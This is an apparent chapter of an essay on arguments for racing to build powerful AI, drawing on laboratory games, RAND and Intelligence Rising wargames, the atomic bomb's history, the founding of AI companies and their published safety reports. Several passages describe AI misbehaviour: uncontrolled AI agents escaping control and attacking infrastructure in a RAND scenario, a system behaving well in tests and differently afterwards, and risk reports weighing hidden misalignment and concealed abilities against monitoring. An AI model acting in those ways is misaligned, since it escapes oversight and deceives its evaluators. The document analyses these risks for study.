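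This is the most useful laboratory result for assessing the claim that no agreement could stop both sides (premise 6). It suggests that many people who strike first would accept mutual disarmament if it protected them equally well. But the blue button disarmed the opponent instantly, without permission, and left no way to cheat. An agreement on AI needs the rival's consent and a way to verify compliance, so it would offer frightened governments less protection than the button offered the students.

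### What the laboratory leaves out

The small stakes are the obvious weakness. The Chinese students were playing for 15 yuan at most, and nobody can infer from their choices how a president would treat the risk of nuclear war. People might be far more careful or far more frightened when a strike could kill millions.

The rules also favour striking in ways the real world may not. The first strike always works, the victim can never retaliate, and the players cannot talk to each other. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrents, a state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme would have to expect retaliation. Other rules favour restraint, because neither player is growing stronger and a player who waits out the 30 seconds is permanently safe.

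For preemption arguments, the most important limitation of these experiments is that no player is worse than any other. A strike hurts only the opponent, and the winner gains no power over anyone else. The experiments can therefore show that fear is enough to cause an attack, but they do not test premise 3, that the rival's control would be worse than ours, or the saviour premium that comes from believing it.

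A modified game could test whether people strike first for the common good. Each player might learn how generously the other had treated strangers in an earlier round, and the faster player would then win the right to divide a sum of money among several bystanders. Generous players who struck to keep a selfish opponent from dividing the money would be preempting for the common good. But if selfish players struck just as often and gave the same reason, the experiment would have reproduced the problem of every faction ranking itself best.

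### Races played out around a table

Simulation exercises about AI restore some of the context missing from laboratory experiments. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it structured rules at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe patterns that recurred in 43 games over four years, drawing on the facilitators' experience.

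The designers found that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The designers said that concern about this had grown over time.

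In these games, then, the side that was losing sometimes attacked, which is what the commitment problem predicts.

The games are a rough guide at best. A pattern reported as happening "sometimes" could have appeared in three games or twenty. The facilitators who noticed the patterns also knew the theories that predict them, and people tend to remember the sessions that fit. Because the game simulates conditions that resemble a race, a race developing in it is only weak evidence that one would develop in the real world. Its rules also partly determine how dangerous racing is and how much cooperation helps.

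Military action also carries less risk in a game than in reality. Nobody dies, and a team that is about to lose has no future beyond the session to protect. Players who know the session is about to end may attack because they no longer fear retaliation, or because an attack makes a better ending.

The game still has a large advantage over an essay about strategy because real people play the rival, so a team that seeks a commanding lead sees how its opponents react.

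### RAND's imagined crises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn of a new development halfway through, and recommend a course of action to the president. Girven, writing for the RAND team, reported that it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

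Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. At the usual group size, the six runs would have had 60 to 96 players in total. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

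The scenario assumes much of premise 2, since the rival has decided to try. The players still disagreed about what to do. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and they gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI at the risk of destabilising relations with China. Their preferred response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which Katzke and Futerman feared a race would also require.

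Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese AI or speed up American AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an "entente with China". This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's entente strategy.

Even among people who had heard the same alarming report about the rival, the decision depended on whether the prize would be decisive and whether the attempt was safe (premises 1 and 5). Advocates who focus mainly on proving that China is racing may be arguing about the wrong premise. The players seem to have noticed this problem, because they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage.

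Predd and colleagues do not say how many players took each view, and the players' beliefs could have shaped their recommendations or the reverse. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find it easier to believe in a decisive advantage. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect a lasting advantage and the other half that experts don't, then comparing what the groups recommend.

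All the players are on the American side, and China's moves are scripted. An aggressive recommendation therefore meets only the reaction, if any, that the designers wrote in advance. The exercise can show how American officials might talk themselves into or out of a bid for dominance, but not whether China would respond with its own bid, which is how the security dilemma causes harm.

### Who played, and whom they blamed

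In another report of the *Infinite Potential* series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give more detail about the players in a second scenario, Robot Insurgency. Its four runs had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run all 11 players had government experience, while in another 9 of the 12 were junior analysts. RAND mostly looked for people who had worked on AI policy, shown an interest in it or held national security posts that AGI might affect. A real meeting of the council would probably include more people who had never thought about AGI.

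The simulated crisis begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and America should move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

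Players in all four runs also looked for measures that would help no matter who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These measures are similar to the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, and they would not threaten a country that turned out to be innocent.

The players made their first recommendations without knowing who was behind the attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems around the world. A government that had spent that week mobilising against China would now need China's help. RAND's designers chose the culprit in advance to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise does not show how likely such an attack is.

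## The atomic bomb as a historical test

The atomic bomb is the best documented case of people developing a dangerous technology because a worse actor might do so first. The physicists who began work on it feared a German bomb. They waited about five years to find out whether Germany was building one, whereas RAND's players learned who was behind the attack within the session.

### The warnings of 1939

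The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter called powerful new bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain" than a chain reaction (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Einstein (1939) also reported that Germany, the rival, had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

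The letter asked for an official link with physicists, a secure supply of uranium and help funding research. It did not ask for a bomb, and Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme only in October 1941.

Joseph Rotblat had the same idea in Warsaw early in 1939, shortly before he moved to Liverpool. The Independent quotes his fear "that someone would put the idea into practice", but he did not at first think of doing so himself. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that over several months he came to justify the work on the grounds that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. In August he showed his calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could find nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein refused to advise him but said that he would not work on such a thing himself. Germany overran Poland within weeks,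 and Rotblat took his plan to James Chadwick, who led the Liverpool laboratory. Rotblat told WGBH, an American broadcaster, that by 1941 their experiments had shown that a bomb was scientifically feasible.

Bostrom and colleagues credit Rotblat with triggering the British project, but others could have triggered it too. In a March 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working independently of Rotblat in Birmingham, explained how a uranium bomb would work. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the British government's bomb committee to that memorandum. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and two colleagues had filed a patent on a uranium explosive in May 1939.

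If Rotblat had kept quiet, Britain would probably have started work on the bomb at about the same time. So many people could release the idea that one person's silence could not contain it, as in the unilateralist's curse. "Someone else would do it" was therefore true in this case, but the someone else was an ally rather than a worse actor.

### What Germany was doing

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States. When Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

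Popp and colleagues estimate what Germany could have achieved by comparing its resources with those used by the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. A uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, because the American enrichment plants cost about $1.2 billion and, by the end of the war, used close to 1% of US electricity. Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had begun a large, coordinated effort by about the middle of 1940. It had just defeated France then, and its leaders saw no need for a new weapon.

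Germany never made that effort. Its army gave up the uranium project in 1942, after an order to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. Its industry made about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal in that time, while a single American reactor at Oak Ridge contained 100,000 kilograms. Nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound basis for deciding whether to build a bomb.

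Popp and colleagues conclude that the German scientists did not try to build an atomic bomb. The historian Mark Walker, whose account they dispute, says the answer depends on what "try" means, because the scientists may have done all they could with the materials they had. On either account, Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

The German scientists also misjudged the race. In 1945 the British secretly recorded ten of them in captivity, and the news of Hiroshima surprised them. According to Physics World, German scientists had believed they were ahead. Germany had in fact barely started, while the Allies were far ahead but feared they were losing. Germany also knew nothing about the Manhattan Project and so had no reason to respond to it, which makes this a poor test of whether a bid for dominance provokes a rival. AI companies announce their models and data centres, so a rival is much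 more likely to notice such a bid.

### What the Allies could have known

Some evidence that Germany had no crash programme to build an atomic bomb was available early. Peierls read the German scientific journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of one. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in those journals during the war, many by the scientists a bomb project would have needed. Soviet scientists correctly inferred that there was no crash programme because Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays.

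In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, and warned that the ignorance might be faked. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such clues as proof. Better information may therefore not calm a race, because a sufficiently frightened government can interpret every reassuring sign as a trick.

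Better evidence came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got towards a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told its members that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. In November 1944, the mission captured papers at the University of Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*).

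### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat joined Los Alamos in early 1944. He recalled that in October Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. His interviewer questioned the date, a month before Strasbourg, but Rotblat was sure of it. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file falsely accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets, and they insisted he tell no one why he was leaving.

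In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

The project's purpose had also gradually changed, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for a first strike on Japan. Rotblat wrote that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In the 1989 interview, Rotblat made the weaker claim that Groves had called this one purpose of the project. By mid-1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and Popp and colleagues think it had too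 much momentum by then to be stopped.

Rotblat's account of his motives needs some caution. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay suggests, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his story. But he was consistent about his main reason for leaving. In emails described in The New York Review of Books, he said he left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark.

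In 1985 he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. According to the Israeli website Madan, Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb had given him "some justification".

### Which premises held

| Premise | On the evidence of 1939 to 1942 | What proved true |
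|---|---|---|
| 1. The bomb gives a decisive advantage | Plausible, if one bomb could destroy a port | Doubtful: four years of monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union |
| 2. Germany will get it if we hold back | Reasonable to fear | False |
| 3. German control would be worse | Very strong | True |
| 4. Our attempt will succeed | Uncertain | True, but only after Germany had surrendered |
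| 5. The attempt will not cause a comparable disaster | Hard for anyone to judge | Still open: two destroyed cities and an arms race, but no nuclear war so far |
| 6. No agreement could stop both sides | Very strong, with the two sides at war | Probably true of Hitler, though nobody tried |

The decision to begin was sound even though premise 2 turned out to be false. Research was cheap at first, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war, so even a one in ten chance of such a monopoly was a good reason to investigate. If Germany had begun in 1940 and the Allies had ignored the danger, London might have been the first city attacked with an atomic bomb. Belfield, who calls the race a mistake, accepts that the scientists were "arguably right" to join it given what they knew.

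What happened after the German threat disappeared is harder to defend. Building a deterrent against Germany resembles staying at the frontier, the mildest of the three acts that preemption arguments support. The need to deter Germany did not justify using the bomb on another country. Supporters of the bombing argued separately that it would shorten the war with Japan, but that argument was not what had persuaded people like Rotblat to start work on the bomb.

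Belfield thinks the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. Without their work, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would perhaps have been easier to negotiate. This is speculation, but it is clearer that the Manhattan Project, which was meant to keep the bomb from Hitler, helped Stalin to get it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Belfield attributes its speed to espionage inside the project.

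### Proposals to threaten or attack the Soviet Union

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb led to a new preemption argument. The United States could act while only one side had the bomb, or wait until both did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly to establish a world government that would control atomic weapons.

In a letter of September 1945, Bertrand Russell wrote that an American war on Russia within two years was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. The next month he proposed in an article that the Soviet Union be asked to join an international confederation. If it refused after being given time to consider, he wrote, a war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told an audience in London that a strong alliance could threaten Russia with war unless it joined,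 and he was inclined to think it would give way.

Bertrand Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the American plan for international control of atomic energy. In a private letter that May he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." In November, after a talk at Westminster School, he said that if Russian aggression continued, he would prefer war before Russia had the bomb to either war afterwards or submission. About a week later he denied having urged immediate war.

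Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's position. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) argues that Russell publicly supported a conditional form of preventive war from 1945 to 1947, believing that the threat would probably work. Perkins thinks only the private letter of May 1948 combines the threat with an expectation that it would fail. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) rejects the term and describes a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins later replied that he did not much mind which name people used, as long as they agreed that Russell favoured war if the Soviets refused. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought that threatening war was almost the same as calling for it when the ultimatum required a state to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and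 make war, and could have kept its socialism.

Russell made the dispute worse by contradicting himself. In 1953 he called it a slander to say that he had supported a preventive atomic war. The Spectator (1996) reports that when the BBC asked him about it in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it". Bone records that the Cambridge University Labour Club had already voted by 28 to 8, in November 1950, to condemn his statements on preventive war as incompatible with being its president.

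Perkins's reading fits most of the public statements, but a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out, as Russell said in 1959. His policy therefore depended on a forecast of how Stalin would respond, and he lost confidence in that forecast within three years.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the bomb, went further. According to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by then, so he was arguing for an attack before it could build many.

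Perkins notes that the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks between 1946 and 1950. He treats these plans as advocacy for such attacks, though armed forces also plan for wars that nobody intends to start. President Truman's government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1947, when Russell was predicting a short war, the United States had only about a dozen bombs. Premise 1 was therefore much weaker than Russell supposed, even though the American monopoly was real.

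Russell expected that without a world government, a great war would break out sooner or later. The arms race he feared did follow, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war. That is strong evidence against the view that such a war was nearly certain, but it doesn't show that waiting was safe. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, so an advocate of preventive war could say that the world was lucky. But a preventive war would certainly have caused the deaths that waiting only risked.

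### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon gain a commanding lead in intercontinental missiles, which could destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, described the episode in a memoir that Belfield draws on. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 found that it had four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

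The new figure changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims as well as of the military balance. Analysts had inferred those aims partly from weapons that did not exist, and Ellsberg had believed that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. He had to abandon that belief because the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". A weaker side may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack and so persuade the stronger side to race. Secrecy then helped the error persist. Officials had sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy, and they classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. The United States continued its missile build-up even after the error was corrected, as it had with the atomic bomb.

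Belfield adds the example of the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates of Soviet long-range bombers were in the hundreds. The Soviet Union had 30 of its main new model in 1956 and built only 93 in total. Soviet leaders made the same error when they assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union secretly built the largest in history.

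These examples do not show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen cases that supported his warning, and he agreed that he was offering a cautionary tale rather than a general pattern. He also mentions that American officials made the opposite error when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, which took it four years.

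### From the bomb to AI

The comparison with the bomb is in some ways too favorable to the case for racing to build AI. A bomb does nothing until people use it, so the side that built it first could be sure of controlling it. A faction that wins a race to superintelligence might not control what it has built, and the history of the Manhattan Project does not test that part of premise 5. The physicists could also check their understanding with a test explosion before anyone relied on the weapon, whereas a superintelligent system might behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

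In other ways the comparison is unfair to advocates. Forgoing advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines and faster economic growth, while leaving the bomb unbuilt required no such sacrifice. Advocates are also unlikely to be as wrong about premise 2 as the Allies were about Germany, because other companies and countries are visibly building powerful AI. They could still be wrong about how close a rival is to a decisive lead, or whether it wants one. Ellsberg and his colleagues made that kind of mistake about the Soviet Union, which did have missiles.

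The most useful lesson for AI is to decide in advance what would justify stopping. In 1942, the Allies could have decided what evidence about Germany would lead them to reconsider, and told the scientists when they found it. They did neither, and by 1944 the project had acquired new purposes and a huge workforce. A faction that builds AI because it fears a particular rival could set such a condition and let people outside the project judge whether it has been met. It would have to set the condition early, while it still had little to lose by stopping.

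American restraint after 1945 is harder to learn from because it is a single case. The United States did not start a preventive war during its four years of nuclear monopoly, and there was no nuclear war in the decades that followed. Good judgement, fear of retaliation and luck could each explain much of that record, and nobody can know how often the same situation would have ended in disaster.

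## AI companies founded to keep AI from someone worse

The founders of several AI companies acted in peacetime on a fear similar to that of the physicists who worked for wartime governments and feared a German bomb. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

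That exchange led to OpenAI. Two of the people who later left it, Dario Amodei and Musk, went on to start competitors.

| Company | Worse actor the founders feared | What they promised | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Google DeepMind | A nonprofit with no need to make money | OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 |
| Anthropic (2021) | Developers less serious about safety, including OpenAI | Not to train a model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
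| xAI (2023) | OpenAI and Google | An AI that would be safe because it sought the truth | The promise is too vague to check |

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk wrote to his OpenAI co-founders in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough when he and Musk discussed it.

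The founders promised to act differently. Altman first planned for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide. In November 2015 Altman added that the bylaws would require board consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company.

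OpenAI also promised to spread its technology widely, but its leaders privately qualified that promise within a month of the launch. A correspondent had warned Musk that publishing everything could help someone reckless build a dangerous system. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the result, and Musk agreed.

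The new laboratory started competing with DeepMind at once. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers. The next day, OpenAI raised the salary of everyone on the founding team by $100,000. In an email two months later, which OpenAI (2024) published, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months, and wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

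That advice is sensible for a business but dangerous for anyone deciding whether a rival justifies a race. A faction that deliberately overestimates its rival will also overestimate q, the chance that the rival seizes control if the faction holds back. Musk seems to have overestimated Google. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

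The fear had some basis, though. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He thought building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Donations were unlikely to cover that, so the founders began planning a for-profit company. OpenAI's promise to stay free of financial pressure conflicted with its founding purpose, because getting ahead of Google required money on Google's scale.

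Musk and Brockman also discussed China as a rival. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He said this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and listed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018 and, at some unknown date, a government project.

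### The founders' fear of each other

According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive during negotiations over the for-profit. In a September 2017 email, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted a board of perhaps sixteen people and would appoint four of them. He wrote that he and his co-founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them.

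Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and said they shared that fear. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if ...". Whatever he intended at the time, they expected him to keep absolute control once the company was making real progress. This is Fearon's commitment problem inside a single company, since nothing could hold Musk to his promise once he had the power to break it.

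They also asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals, and they couldn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money distract them from the question of control. They wrote that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean because doing so had seemed "so hubristic".

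Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, and in February 2018 he resigned as co-chair. OpenAI published these emails while defending itself against him in court, so it had good reason to choose ones that made him look bad, though the "Honest Thoughts" email is unflattering to Altman too.

The four men had agreed about Google and worked together for almost two years, but they still could not agree that any one of them was safe to put in charge. As founders of OpenAI, they did not know one another's intentions well enough to rely on them. Many preemption arguments leave out this problem by treating "we" as a single actor that at least knows its own intentions.

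In January 2018 Brockman proposed two commitments that might have limited the race. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and it should make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a company that the nonprofit would control, with a cap on investors' profits. Altman later told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise enough money and still give AGI to humanity, and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

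### Anthropic and the race to the top

According to Frontier Voices, a website that collects statements by AI leaders, Amodei left OpenAI because he was not convinced that it had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. He and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's case for competing is more modest than the one in Altman's first email. The company told Fortune (2025) that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". It needs to claim only that it is more careful than its average competitor and that its example improves the others.

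Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that a company can raise the industry's standards by showing that responsible development is possible. He said he had repeatedly learned that this works far better when the company is at the frontier. The argument gives a safety-minded company a reason to build the most capable models it can.

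The best-known promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions the company would take as its models became more capable. Its core pledge was that Anthropic would never train a model without adequate safeguards already in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

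Kaplan's reasoning repeats premise 2. If others will build dangerous models anyway, a company that stops alone loses its influence and may prevent very little. But a pledge to stop is useful mainly when stopping is hard, and stopping is hardest when competitors are moving fast. A pledge that a company drops under those conditions would rarely have stopped anything. Anyone who used the pledge to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI after its publication in 2023 was relying on a difference that competition later removed.

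Anthropic can point to other costly acts. Amodei's list includes:

- helping to pass SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically risky;
- strong filters against biological weapons, which Amodei says have blocked possible attempts at misuse;
- delaying the release of its Mythos model;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China.

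The law is probably the best of these examples, because it applies to competitors regardless of what they think of Anthropic. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws, criticized Amodei over Anthropic's speed and influence. Calvin cited an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that does AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also quoted Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the remark better.

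But the remark follows naturally from the race to the top. If influence depends on being at the frontier, each advance by a competitor is a reason to go faster. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company as one of the most aggressive at scaling up its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI.

### xAI and Musk v. OpenAI

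According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Someone can consistently want everyone to pause and prepare in case they don't, but a competitor who saw both acts had little reason to believe that Musk would hold back if others did.

That April, Musk told Carlson he wanted to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google, an AI that sought the truth above all. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people because it would find them interesting. OpenAI's founders had promised a particular legal structure, and Anthropic had promised particular precautions. Musk offered a theory about what an AI's goals would lead it to do, which outsiders can't check the way they can check whether a company is a nonprofit.

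In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI. Semafor reports that he accused Altman of converting it into a business, saying he "stole a charity", and that OpenAI's lawyers called this "a case of sour grapes". Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Ruwitch, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

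On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises. The trial made much of the record public but produced no judgment on it. A promise to use AI for humanity's benefit may be hard to enforce, even for someone who helped write it.

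OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that Musk was trying to slow a competitor. He denied it, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* said the timing of his filings did little to help him. By then xAI had merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. In June 2026 another judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal its trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

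### Testing the claim to be safer

Anthropic has published more evidence about its own safety than it would if it only wanted to look good. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

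Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the risk report that gave the new estimate, Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its bioweapon filters to conversations between its models and paid contractors. Those filters are among the precautions Amodei lists as evidence that Anthropic puts safety first.

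Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low because the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

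This gives little support to the claim that Anthropic is the safer developer. Limited capability would make any company's models comparatively safe, even a careless company's, and Anthropic is working to remove that protection by building more capable models. The saviour premium depends on a difference between two developers, and METR's review assessed only one.

A comparison would need outsiders to examine each company in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a first attempt, covering the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

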